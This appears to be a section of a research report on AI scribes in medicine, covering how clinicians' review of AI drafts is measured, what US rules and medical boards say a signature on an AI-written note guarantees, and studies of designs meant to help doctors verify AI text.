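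The *share of notes left unedited* is a simpler measure, but it is no easier to interpret. A doctor may leave a draft unedited because it is correct, because they didn't read it, or because they saw an error and thought it too minor to fix. An edited note may also be unsafe, as the experiment with replies to patients showed.

Differences between clinicians are a useful place to start an investigation. At UC Davis, the average share of words changed ranged from 1.9% for one physician to 69.3% for another. The physician who changed the least may be a careless editor, or may speak in a way that the scribe handles well. Someone would have to compare a sample of that physician's notes with the recordings to find out.

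In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) compared editing time when clinicians used Abridge's AI scribe and when they wrote notes in the usual way. The study covered 14 emergency departments in one US health system between May 2024 and June 2025. Among the 164 clinicians compared, the median editing time was 19.2 minutes with AI and 18.4 without. The median difference between a clinician's own times with and without AI was about ten seconds, with a confidence interval from one minute less to a minute and a half more.

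The absence of a large drop in editing time is some evidence that clinicians were not signing most AI notes unread, but the study's definition of editing time weakens that evidence. Timing started when the clinician first typed or placed the cursor in the text, so it missed any earlier reading. The measure also left out periods of more than 60 seconds without keyboard or mouse activity, which could include careful reading. The researchers excluded notes with an editing time of zero as implausible, although signing a draft without touching it could produce that value. Editing time also covered the whole note, including sections that the scribe did not draft. Kashiouris and colleagues did not assess whether the notes were accurate.

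A very short time between opening a draft and signing it can show that nobody read it properly. The emergency study with 248 notes estimated reading time at about 240 words a minute, at which its median draft of 168 words would take 42 seconds. A doctor who signs such a draft ten seconds after first opening it can't have read it all carefully. A gap of five minutes is harder to interpret, because she may have read the draft twice or been interrupted by a phone call.

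Many studies instead report the time from the end of the visit to the finished note, which mainly shows when clinicians do their paperwork. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, the median time to close an encounter fell from 24.4 to 17.3 hours among clinicians with a scribe, but their median time in notes per appointment fell only from 7.5 to 7.0 minutes.

In the 14 emergency departments, clinicians finished AI-assisted notes an average of 21.3 hours after deciding whether to admit the patient or send them home, compared with 24.9 hours for other notes. A few very late notes may have raised both averages. But a clinician who reviews a draft the next day, after seeing many other patients, remembers less of the visit to check it against.

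### Months of use, and harm to patients

Clinicians use scribes for more of their notes over time. During the main emergency department study, the median clinician who had adopted the scribe used it for 16.2% of notes. About a year after it became widely available, 77.3% of active users used it for more than 40%. If familiarity makes people less careful, they should edit less over the same period, but no published study seems to have tracked the same clinicians' editing month by month.

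Such a study would also need to check the notes for errors, because better drafts need less editing. The vendor may have improved the model, and clinicians learn to say aloud what the scribe needs to record. When a patient points to a rash, one of the Irvine interviewees says that it is on the right arm. Others summarise the plan at the end of the visit. Researchers could compare signed notes with recordings in the first month and again a year later to see whether the drafts had improved or clinicians were reviewing them less carefully. If clinicians were editing less and the signed notes contained no more errors than before, the change would be harmless.

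There is less evidence of harm to patients than of errors. *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025) reports on a randomised trial in which 238 physicians used Microsoft's DAX Copilot, used Nabla, or worked as usual. It ran from November 2024 to January 2025, and physicians used a scribe in about 15,000 visits. They said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", and the trial recorded one mild adverse event. The pilots and editing studies did not follow patients after the clinician signed, so they can't show whether an error in the record changed anyone's treatment. The best-known examples, such as the "continue chemotherapy" error that Meijer and de Jong caught in Amsterdam, are near misses.

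Harm from a signed error would be difficult to trace. A doctor might base a patient's treatment on a false diagnosis of diabetes months later, with no reason to suspect that it came from an AI scribe. By then the clinic or its vendor may have deleted the recording. A hospital that keeps the original drafts could still show that the error was in the AI's text when the clinician signed it, but not what the patient had said. Someone also has to notice the mistake to report it, and the clinician best placed to notice it already missed it when signing the note.

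## What a clinician's signature on an AI draft guarantees

When a doctor signs a note, the EHR records her name and the time. Her signature also attests that she takes responsibility for the entry. Other people may assume it means more than that. The next doctor may think she read every line, and the patient may think the whole note is true.

Suppose an AI draft wrongly lists diabetes among a patient's conditions and a doctor, Dr Lee, signs it. Her signature could stand for four different claims:

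- Identity: Dr Lee signed the note, and nobody else did.
- Responsibility: Dr Lee answers for what is in it.
- Reading: Dr Lee read the note before she signed.
- Truth: the patient has diabetes.

A clinician's signature on an AI-drafted note identifies her and makes her responsible for the note, as long as nobody else used her login. It doesn't guarantee that she read the note, and a false diagnosis stays false however carefully she read it. US rules on medical records are much better at establishing who signed and who is responsible than at ensuring that the signer read the note or that it is accurate.

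### Hospital records and Medicare claims

Hospitals that take part in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, must follow the federal rule 42 CFR 482.24 (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). It requires every entry in a patient's record to be legible, complete, dated, timed and "authenticated" by the person responsible for providing or evaluating the service. The rule itself does not require anyone to read the entry.

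The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, goes further in its guidance for hospital inspectors. Its *Revised Appendix A, "Interpretive Guidelines for Hospitals"* (2009) requires hospitals to have each author take a specific action to verify that the entry is theirs, or that they are responsible for it, and that it is accurate. A doctor who signs a note therefore vouches for its accuracy and takes responsibility for it.

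The guidance deals only indirectly with whether doctors read what they sign. A doctor cannot authenticate an entry she has no way to review, such as one not yet transcribed, and a hospital cannot treat her silence as approval once a deadline has passed. These provisions would stop a hospital from automatically filing AI drafts after 48 hours unless the doctor objected, but a doctor could still open a draft and sign it at once.

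CMS also accepts one signature for a large amount of text that the signer did not write. A doctor using a preprinted order set on paper signs the last page and initials her changes. If the order set is a single electronic document, she does not need to initial them. This makes sense for a standard order set because the hospital can check it once and reuse it, but every AI draft is new, so nobody has checked it before the doctor sees it.

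Inspectors check a sample of records for legibility, completeness, dates and signatures, and check whether clinicians authenticate documents after they are created. They might notice that nothing else in the chart supports Dr Lee's entry about diabetes. But the inspection steps do not include comparing a note with what the patient said, so a hospital could pass with many notes that nobody had read. CMS's *Technical Corrections to the State Operations Manual (SOM) Appendix A* (March 2026) does not list this part of the guidance among its changes.

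Medicare has separate signature rules for payment, which its contractors apply when they review claims. CMS's *Chapter 3 Revisions (Segment 1) in Publication (Pub.) 100-08 Program Integrity Manual* (2024), in force since 17 January 2025, covers AI directly. A doctor who signs a human scribe's note "affirms the note adequately documents the care provided", and CMS requires the same affirmation when AI transcribes the entry. LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements* reports that a CMS fact sheet dated July 2025 also requires a signature on records that AI or dictation software transcribed.

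"Adequately documents" is a weaker claim than "accurate". A note could describe a knee examination well enough to justify the bill and still contain a false family history. The manual defines a handwritten signature as a sign of "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation", so a doctor can sign to show only acceptance, without knowing what is in the note. The manual is more explicit about rubber stamps, which it allows for doctors who cannot sign because of a disability. A doctor who uses one certifies that she has reviewed the document.

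The payment rules also treat AI as if it took dictation, but an ambient scribe leaves things out and words the rest itself. CMS already has a stricter rule for notes by someone who composes text. Under CMS's *Complying with Medicare Signature Requirements* (2024), a doctor with a human scribe only has to sign the entry and need not record who transcribed it, but a doctor who relies on a medical student's note must "review and verify" it. An AI scribe is more like the student because it composes the note. If CMS applied the student rule to AI drafts, reading them would become an explicit condition of payment.

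If a signature is missing, Medicare may refuse to pay, though the doctor can often fix this by sending an attestation later. CGS Medicare, a Medicare contractor, offers a sample statement in which the doctor declares the information "true, accurate and complete to the best of my knowledge" and accepts that falsification could make her liable. CMS does not require that wording. Dr Lee could honestly sign the sample statement if she had never noticed the line about diabetes.

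Under Medicare's manual, a doctor's signed attestation is not enough by itself to show that a patient needed an item or service. The medical record has to support it. If an AI scribe drafted that record, the supporting evidence may be text that the doctor barely checked. The manual also states that when a note does not justify something a doctor ordered, the patient or the supplier may have to pay for it. If a scribe left out the breathlessness that led a doctor to order home oxygen, the patient could be billed for equipment she needed.

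### A duty to review, from the medical boards and Texas

State medical boards license and discipline doctors in the US. In April 2024 their national federation, the FSMB, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, which holds the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI. Under the statement, physicians must still review records created with AI and make sure the data are accurate. JD Supra notes that the statement is not binding but indicates how the boards may judge a complaint. Inadequate records were the basis for 6% of the boards' disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019. The World Medical Association likewise leaves ultimate clinical responsibility with the physician.

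For diagnostic and treatment advice, FSMB expects doctors to record how they used the AI's output, whether or not they followed it. A doctor who follows the advice should be prepared to explain why, while a doctor who departs from it should write down her reasons and be ready to defend them if the patient does badly. On a busy day, this extra work gives her a reason to go along with the AI, when a safeguard against overreliance should do the opposite.

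Texas's *S.B. No. 1188* made review a legal duty when it took effect on 1 September 2025. Lawmakers changed the duty considerably before they passed the bill.

| Version of the Texas bill | When a clinician had to review | Purpose or standard of the review |
|---|---|---|
| As introduced | Use of AI "for diagnostic or other purposes" | Ensure the information is accurate before it enters the record |
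| Before the House amendment | Diagnostic use | Ensure the data are accurate and properly managed |
| As enacted | Diagnostic use | Follow the Texas Medical Board's standards for medical records |

The Texas bill, as first introduced, would have required clinicians to ensure the accuracy of everything they took from an AI tool, including a routine visit note. The later wording, in a Texas Legislature analysis, is almost the same as FSMB's. An amendment in the Texas House then replaced the accuracy requirement with the board's standards.

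A duty to ensure accuracy requires a result, so Dr Lee would breach it by missing one false line, even after a careful reading. The same reading could satisfy a duty to review, which concerns only what she does. The final version is fairer to doctors, because nobody catches every error, but it guarantees less to patients.

How much a signature guarantees depends on the board's standards. The Texas Medical Board's *Medical Records* calls for a complete, contemporaneous and legible account of each visit, and for current and accurate information in any pre-populated fields. If an AI draft counts as pre-populated fields, the rule restores the accuracy requirement that the House removed. But the rule was probably not written with AI drafts in mind, and a doctor could argue that a field is a box on a form, not a page of prose. *Revised TMB rules now in effect*, from the malpractice insurer TMLT,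 describes the record rules that took effect in January 2025 as shorter and less detailed than the ones they replaced.

The law may not cover ordinary ambient scribes. It applies to AI "for diagnostic purposes", which includes recommending a diagnosis or treatment from the patient's record. It therefore seems to cover a scribe that also suggests a diagnosis, but not one that only writes up the conversation. Many products do both, or may do so after the next software update.

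The penalties apply even if no patient is harmed. The state can seek up to $5,000 for each negligent violation in a year and up to $25,000 for each knowing one, and a regulator can suspend or revoke a licence after three violations. A clinician who uses AI for diagnosis must also tell patients, even after reviewing the output. TMLT's *Texas physicians must disclose use of AI under new state rules* lists these requirements as in effect in 2026.

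### California, where review removes the label

California made the opposite choice about disclosure. Since January 2025, California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence in Health Care Services* (2024), usually called AB 3030, has required clinics and doctors' offices to include a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human when they use generative AI to write to patients about their care. The requirement does not apply if a licensed or certified provider has "read and reviewed" the message.

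The law therefore gives clinics an incentive to read messages, which the signature rules mostly fail to do. A clinic can leave the AI disclaimer off a message only if someone reads it first. But the exemption is a single sentence, reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws, and it sets no standard for how closely the provider must read. In practice, a clinic's main evidence that someone read a message may be that someone clicked to send it.

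The AI label also comes off when a doctor reads the draft carelessly or happens to miss an error. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, most physicians failed to correct a draft reply about a stomach virus. If a doctor in California read and sent that reply, the parents would receive bad advice that appeared to be entirely the doctor's own.

An earlier version of the bill would have told patients more. According to a California Assembly committee's analysis, reviewed messages would still have carried the disclaimer, which could have added that a clinician had reviewed the text. Enforcement would have been weaker, though, because nobody could have lost a licence solely for breaking the law. The final act gives the state's medical boards jurisdiction over violations by physicians, so they can punish doctors who send unlabelled messages without reading them.

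Side by side, the rules treat the four claims like this:

| Rule or statement | Identity | Responsibility | Reading | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital rule and CMS guidance | Required | Required | Signer must be able to review the entry | Signer verifies accuracy |
| CMS payment manual | Required where a signature is needed | Signer affirms the note | Not explicit for AI text | Note "adequately documents" the care |
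| FSMB statement (not binding) | Not addressed | Physician | Duty to review | Purpose of the review |
| Texas SB 1188 | Not addressed | Clinician faces penalties | Required for diagnostic use | Depends on the board's standards |
| California AB 3030 | Not addressed | Physicians answer to their board | Required to omit the disclaimer | Not addressed |

### When a signed error harms a patient

Suppose another doctor, Dr Patel, believes Dr Lee's note and prescribes a drug that lowers blood sugar. The patient does not have diabetes, and she collapses at the wheel of her car. To win a negligence claim against Dr Lee, she would generally have to prove that Dr Lee owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonably careful doctor, and caused her injury by doing so.

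The signature would make it hard for Dr Lee to disown the note. If the hospital had kept the draft, she could show that the AI wrote the false line, but she adopted that line when she signed. Her signature would not settle whether she was negligent, but the patient's lawyer would have a strong argument that she was if the log showed that she had signed a long draft five seconds after opening it.

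The case would be harder if Dr Lee had read the note and missed the error. Her lawyer might call an expert to testify that most doctors would have missed it too, and planted-error experiments offer some support for that. The patient's expert could reply that missing the error was careless even if most doctors would have done the same, and that adding a new diagnosis to a record calls for more care than correcting punctuation. If the court accepted the first argument, the patient might get no compensation from Dr Lee, even though every rule on records made her responsible for the note.

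FSMB's position is stricter than ordinary negligence law because it would hold physicians accountable for "any harms that occur" from their use of AI, while a patient in court normally has to prove fault. However, the statement concerns professional discipline and does not determine who pays compensation.

Dr Patel may share the blame, since a blood test would have shown that the patient did not have diabetes. The hospital may be liable too, because an employer usually answers for its employees' negligence, although many US doctors are not employed by the hospital where they work. The patient could also argue that the hospital itself was careless, for example because it knew that doctors were signing drafts unread and did nothing. A contract between the hospital and the scribe's vendor can determine which of them bears a cost, but it should not by itself determine what the patient can claim,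 because she never agreed to it.

### Does responsibility make clinicians check?

Defenders of the present system argue that somebody has to answer for a medical record, and that the clinician who saw the patient is the obvious person. She has information that was not available to the model, she could lose her licence, and the next doctor can ring her to ask what she meant. An unsigned AI note would lack these advantages. Holding her responsible also gives her a reason to read the draft before she signs it.

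Critics reply that a signature determines who is blamed for an error but doesn't make anyone check for one. UCSF cannot ensure that its physicians read a note before signing it, and Wachter doubts that he stays attentive after a long run of good drafts. A hospital that knows this can still adopt the tool, book more patients into the time it saves, and leave doctors responsible for the mistakes.

Both arguments can be right. There is a good case that signing makes a clinician responsible for the draft, as the defenders say, and that this responsibility still doesn't make clinicians read drafts enough, as the critics say. The planted-error experiments do not settle how much reading responsibility leads to, since nobody could sue or discipline the participants over a simulated patient. Real liability may make doctors considerably more careful.

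A rough calculation with invented numbers suggests why the effect might still be small. Suppose careful reading takes a minute longer than skimming and catches every serious error, while skimming catches none. Suppose also that one draft in 20 contains such an error, and that one missed error in 1,000 leads to a complaint against the doctor. A doctor who skims would then face one complaint per 20,000 notes, or one about every four and a half years if she signs 20 notes a day on 220 days a year.

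Reading those 20,000 notes carefully would take her about 333 hours. It would remove 1,000 serious errors, one for every 20 minutes of reading, which is an excellent use of time for patients. The legal benefit to the doctor is one avoided complaint. She may well think that worth 333 hours, since a complaint can be miserable, but she has to find 20 minutes every working day, and the complaint is years away and may never come. Many doctors will read carefully anyway because they care about their patients, but the threat of liability gives them less additional reason to do so than the harm from errors would justify.

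Boards have little power to correct the imbalance. The FSMB itself says that they regulate doctors, not tools. In its statement, it asks hospitals that choose AI for decision support to train their doctors, show them how well each tool performs and review the tools regularly. A board can discipline a doctor who missed an error, but it has no comparable power over a hospital that ignored this advice.

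### Making the signature mean more

One proposal is to have clinicians state what they checked. A doctor might sign the line "I compared the diagnoses, drugs and plan with the chart" instead of a general "reviewed and signed". The next doctor would then know which parts of the note the signer had checked. A false statement would also be easier to expose, because the chart's access log could show whether the signer had opened it.

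A statement covering just the drugs and the plan would work only if the clinician had to make it herself. If the EHR inserted it into every note, it would soon mean as little as the general version. CMS's hospital guidance requires authors to verify that the whole entry is accurate, so the narrower statement could accompany the existing signature but not replace it.

Labels on AI-written text warn the reader but don't change the signer's duties. Dr Patel might have ordered a blood test if the line about diabetes had been marked as AI-written and unedited. A label on the whole note would help less, especially in a clinic where AI drafts nearly everything, because he would not know which line to doubt. For messages to patients, California adopted a choice between a warning and silence. The wording it discarded, under which a message could disclose both that an AI wrote it and that a clinician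 reviewed it, seems better. It would make some patients distrust good replies, but it would not let a missed error pass as the doctor's own words.

Sampling audits can check more directly whether clinicians read the drafts they sign and whether the notes are true. Medicare already samples claims to detect billing errors. A contractor that suspects a provider of billing wrongly usually examines 20 to 40 claims before committing more staff, while another programme picks claims at random. A hospital could similarly compare a sample of signed notes with recordings of the visits.

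A small sample could reveal frequent serious errors, but finding none would not show that a clinic's notes are safe. If 5% of signed notes contain a serious error, a sample of 30 has about a 79% chance of including at least one of them. If the rate is 1%, the chance falls to 26%, and the hospital would need to sample about 300 notes to raise it to 95%. The hospital would also have to keep recordings long enough to use them.

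Audits would also change the doctor's incentives. In the invented example, a missed error had a one in 1,000 chance of leading to a complaint. If the hospital audited one note in 100, the error would be ten times as likely to be found. A doctor who skimmed all 4,400 of her notes in a year would hear about roughly two serious errors, and the visits might still be recent enough for her to learn from the mistakes.

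Shared liability would give the hospital and the vendor a stronger reason to pay for such audits. The vendor can improve the model, and the hospital controls how many patients a doctor sees in a morning, but neither has much financial reason to act if the doctor bears most of the cost of an error. However, if liability is shared, each party may rely on the others to check. A workable division would tie each party's liability to something it controls. Dr Lee would be liable for signing without reading, the hospital for failing to sample its notes, and the vendor for failing to fix an error that its customers had reported.

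Under CMS's Medicare rules, the person named in an electronic signature and the provider are already both responsible for the authenticity of the information. CMS's hospital guidance also requires hospitals to have a method for making authors verify their entries. Under that guidance, an inspector could ask for evidence that the method works, such as the share of signed AI notes that the hospital had compared with a recording and the number of errors it had found.

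## Tests of designs that help clinicians verify AI text

Doctors who are made responsible for AI drafts still need time to check them. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) estimated that a typical LLM answer about rare diseases contains 28 clinical claims. Checking them all by hand in PubMed, an index of medical papers, would take about 70 minutes. The paper concludes that clinicians won't act on a recommendation they cannot verify. But many physicians in the planted-error experiments let through errors they could have found, which suggests that clinicians do act on text they haven't verified. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to check. If so, designs that make checking quicker should reduce overreliance, provided clinicians use them.

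### Links from a sentence to its source

A provenance link connects a sentence in a draft to the recording, record entry or other source it came from. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* describes these links in the company's AI scribe. When a doctor highlights a phrase of the note in Abridge's web editor, the software highlights the matching passage in the transcript. She can double-click that passage to hear the original audio. If the draft lists a blood thinner, she can check in a few seconds whether the patient said that he takes it or that his wife does.

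These links work only while the recording is kept. Slides from Duke University's clinical research institute (DCRI, 2025) report that in a 2024 study of Abridge's scribe at several sites, clinicians could open the transcript and audio, but the system later erased both. A colleague who doubts a line in a note a year later therefore probably can't check it against the visit, as the doctor who signed the note could.

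Links can also lead to the patient's chart. NYU Langone's hospital summary tool now links every fact in a summary to the clinical note it came from, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'*. The health system added the links after Small and colleagues found more errors in AI drafts than in those written by physicians. It also planned a randomised trial comparing clinicians with and without the tool, but that comparison would not separate the effect of the links from the effect of the summaries.

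*Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* (Parambath, Pulpo and Hartman, 2026) tested a similar design with 46 doctors and medical students between November 2023 and January 2024. When a participant clicked a sentence in an AI summary, the software opened the original note and scrolled to the sentence that matched it best. Participants tried it on invented charts and rated it 86 out of 100 on a standard usability scale. They liked being able to check a surprising statement without searching through a long note.

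Those ratings suggest that clinicians would welcome the links, but they don't show how often a doctor would click them on a busy day or how many errors she would catch. The researchers had refined the summaries with clinicians and did not set out to test accuracy. Two of the three authors are affiliated with the company Abstractive Health.

The software's method of finding sources could also let false statements pass as verified. It scored how similar in meaning each summary sentence was to every sentence in the note, linked the closest one, and classed a score of 0.70 or more as verified. But "the patient has a history of diabetes" and "the patient has no history of diabetes" are very similar sentences, so one could be verified against the other. A doctor who relies on a "verified" label instead of clicking the link will miss the contradiction.

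Links from sentences in the draft to the transcript don't help clinicians find information the draft omitted. Abridge also lets clinicians search the transcript by keyword, which could turn up a penicillin allergy missing from the draft, but only if the doctor thinks to search for it.

### Citations that seem to support the answer

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, published by Chanda and colleagues in August 2026, provides the most detailed evidence on how physicians use sources. The researchers built CORA, an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites the passages it used. They chose Llama-4 Scout to write the answers because a clinic can run it on its own computers, though more accurate models were available.

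Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then after seeing CORA's answer and the passages it cited. They judged whether each passage supported CORA's answer before keeping or changing their own. Accuracy over the 736 decisions rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

| Situation | At least one citation judged supportive | No citation judged supportive |
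|---|---|---|
| Physician wrong, CORA right: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Physician right, CORA wrong: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians followed CORA's advice more often when its citations looked supportive, whether the advice was right or wrong. They accepted correct advice more than twice as often, but they also gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 cases when CORA was wrong.

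The second row covers only 48 decisions. The 95% confidence interval is 17% to 53% for 8 of 23, and 79% to 100% for 23 of 25. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is very uncertain.

The cause is also uncertain because the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had supportive citations. Physicians judged the cited passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found it convincing may have read its sources generously. Those who had guessed at first may have been more willing both to see support and to switch answers. No group saw CORA's answers without citations, so the study cannot show whether physicians would have resisted wrong advice better without citations.

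Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that would settle this. It would pair right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their topic, or with no passages. They cite research in which citations raised people's trust in LLM answers even when the citations were random, which gives some reason to expect an effect.

It was still reasonable to give weight to a supportive citation, because CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters saw support and on 65.8% of the others. Based on the counts, CORA's answer was right in about 87.5% of the 736 decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by always copying it. The dangerous citations concern the right disease or drug but don't establish the answer. In an invented example, a passage recommending a cream for rosacea with pimples seems to support prescribing it for any rosacea, but it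 doesn't show that the cream helps a patient who has only redness.

Conditions in the study were in some ways better than in a clinic. Physicians had to judge every passage before they could continue, and the software highlighted the relevant sentences. The study used only questions for which CORA had judged its evidence sufficient, less than half of the original set. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbook. A respected name might make a weak passage more persuasive.

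### Traffic lights, and what happens when they are wrong

A warning cue directs doctors to doubtful lines instead of leaving them to decide which lines to check, as links do. Qazi and colleagues, who planted errors in diagnostic advice in their 2025 trial, tested such a cue in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026. Seventy-two physicians with training in AI assessed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, beside each recommendation, a numerical rating with a coloured light.

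Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself supplied the confidence ratings, according to the trial's registry entry. The light was red if their average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was above that but below 100%, and green only at 100%. For example, if the usual accuracy were 90%, ratings of 95%, 95% and 70% would average 86.7% and produce a red light. Raising the lowest rating to 85% would bring the average to 91.7% and turn the light orange.

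Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it would be about 15 points per flawed case. The overall gain is about half of the 14 points that physicians lost to planted errors in the 2025 trial. However, the two trials used different physicians and models, and the 2026 trial had no group with error-free advice, so these results don't establish how much of the harm the cues undo. The 2026 trial also tested the lights and the accuracy statement together, so it is unclear which of them helped.

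A green light beside wrong advice could itself cause harm, just as missing alerts misled students in Lyell and colleagues' prescribing experiment. The 7.6-point average doesn't show how physicians responded to a wrong light, but a calculation with invented numbers illustrates how accurate the lights need to be.

Suppose a doctor catches half of all errors without lights. With lights, she catches 90% of the errors marked red but only 20% of the rest, because she checks less carefully when the light isn't red. If the lights mark 80% of errors red, she catches 76% of all errors (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.2). If they mark only 40%, she catches 48%, slightly fewer than without lights. With these numbers, the lights must mark at least 43% of errors red for her to catch as many as she would without them.

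LLMs may mark planted errors more easily than natural ones. When researchers alter ChatGPT's advice, GPT-5.1 can rate the altered version against what it would have written. But GPT-5.1 may give a high rating to a mistake that ChatGPT made unprompted, and so may other LLMs trained on similar text. Researchers could test this by showing the lights beside ChatGPT's own errors.

### Highlighting doses, sides and negations

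Software can also highlight certain kinds of words in every draft without checking whether they are correct. Doses, "left" and "right", and negations such as "no" or "denies" are natural choices, because an error in one of them can change a patient's treatment.

Some of the errors that Williams and colleagues found in GPT-4's emergency summaries are the kind this approach targets. One summary reported a negative HINTS exam, a bedside test of eye movements in dizzy patients, as positive. Another reported an abnormal pelvic CT scan as normal. But fabrications were most common in the plan and in miscellaneous details, and 11 of them concerned follow-up appointments that nobody had arranged. A tool that highlighted only doses, sides and negations would miss these appointments, so it would need to mark the plan as well.

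However, highlights become less useful as software marks more text. If it marks 30 of the 40 claims in a note, the doctor is barely better off than with an unmarked note, but if it marks only five, she may read the other 35 less carefully. Software also can't highlight omissions, such as the injuries and heart murmurs that GPT-4 left out of its summaries.

Readers in the chest CT pilot by Acosta and colleagues did fairly well with highlighted drafts, but every draft was highlighted, so the pilot can't show whether highlighting helped.

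### Recording an answer before seeing the AI's

Cognitive forcing makes users think before they can accept advice, for example by having them record their own answer first. The idea is that a doctor who has committed to a diagnosis will notice when the AI's answer differs from hers and have a reason to question it.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether it matters if physicians see an AI's diagnoses before or after giving their own. From December 2024 to January 2025, 70 US physicians worked through written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnoses first. The other group first answered using ordinary reference sources, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI and kept or revised those answers. The AI also offered both groups a summary of where it agreed and disagreed with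 the physician, with a critique of each diagnosis.

Physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 85%. Those who answered first scored 75% before they saw it and 82% afterwards. The 3-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, the group that saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

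This doesn't show that seeing the AI first is safer. GPT-4 scored 87% on its own, so physicians usually gained by following it, and the researchers planted no errors to test whether physicians would reject them. Seeing the AI first could raise average scores when the AI is accurate but still make physicians more likely to accept its errors. Even without planted errors, physicians who answered first sometimes did worse after seeing the AI's opinion. Their scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 36% of cases and fell in 8%.

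The trial also found that an AI asked for a second opinion may repeat the physician's diagnoses. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the AI had received the physician's answers, compared with 3% when it went first. Those answers sometimes influenced the model even though its instructions were to disregard them. A second opinion that repeats the first adds little, and a doctor who takes it as confirmation may become more confident in a mistake. Software could prevent this by running the model on the case alone and withholding its answer until the doctor has recorded her own.

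Answering before seeing the AI's output may offer limited protection. In the study by Chanda and colleagues, all the physicians committed to an answer before they saw CORA's, but they still gave up 15 right answers when a citation seemed to support a wrong one. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the oncologists wrote their own replies first and still adopted GPT-4's content.

Requiring doctors to answer first on a visit note would mean having them write the note themselves, which defeats the purpose of a scribe. Doctors could instead enter only the diagnosis, any drug changes and the plan before seeing the draft, and the software could then show them where it differs. Some doctors would probably skip even this step, as six of the 43 physicians whom Everett and colleagues assigned to answer first did not always follow the procedure.

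### Software that checks the draft

Another program can compare a draft with the patient's record before the doctor reads it. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) describe a checker they developed at Stanford. It splits a text into claims and uses an LLM to judge whether the record supports each one.

The researchers tested VeriFact on summaries of 100 patients' hospital stays. According to PhysioNet, which hosts the test data, they used both a clinician's summary and an LLM's for each patient. At least three clinicians judged each of the more than 13,000 statements in the summaries. HLTH (2026) reports that VeriFact agreed with the clinicians' verdicts 93.2% of the time, while the highest agreement among the clinicians themselves was 88.5%.

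An agreement rate of 93.2% means that clinicians would dispute two or three of the checker's verdicts in a note with 40 claims. The rate is also a poor measure of how many errors the checker catches. If the record supports 90% of the claims in a draft, a checker that approves everything will agree with a perfect reviewer 90% of the time. A hospital would also want to know what share of false claims the checker flags and what share of true claims it flags by mistake.

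The checker also depends on the record being right. If a doctor signed a false diagnosis of diabetes last year, the old note will seem to support the same false diagnosis in today's draft. A true statement in a visit note can also seem unsupported, because the record won't include something the patient has just mentioned for the first time. A checker for visit notes therefore needs the transcript as well.

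VeriFact's developers conclude that it can help clinicians verify drafts before they enter the record, according to CAP Today's *Anthropic introduces Claude for Healthcare*. This is plausible, but a high agreement rate doesn't show that doctors who see its verdicts sign more accurate notes. Doctors might stop checking the claims it approves.

Scribe companies have built checkers too. Abridge's checker caught 97% of fabricated content in an internal test on more than 10,000 encounters, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, HIT Consultant reports. At the fabrication rate that Asgari and colleagues found, removing 97% of fabrications would reduce the share of 30-sentence notes containing a fabrication from about 36% to about 1.3%. Doctors could not realistically achieve as much by paying closer attention. But Abridge tested its own product on its own data, and the company still tells clinicians to review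 every note.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* finds that LLMs used as automated checkers verify what a note contains but overlook what it leaves out. Checking a note line by line cannot reveal omissions, so software has to start from the transcript, list the facts established in the conversation and look for each one in the note. This will produce many needless warnings, because a good note leaves out much of what people say.

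Clinicians' notes are an unreliable standard for checking an AI draft, although using them would be simpler. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* audited 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections that researchers use as answer keys. Every note had at least one material discrepancy with its transcript, with an average of 10.7 per note in one collection and 7.1 in the other.

In a Stanford pilot with real patients, a system running on Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted daily hospital summaries, cross-checked them and added citations before emailing them to physicians. Over ten weeks, the physicians used the drafts in 57% of cases, according to TechTarget. They gave safety feedback on 100 summaries, reporting omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. This pattern would be expected if the checks caught false statements better than omissions, but physicians may also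 have missed some fabrications. The figures alone don't show how much the checks contributed. The pilot was small, with 11 senior hospital doctors on one unit, as epocrates reports.

### Planting errors in live work

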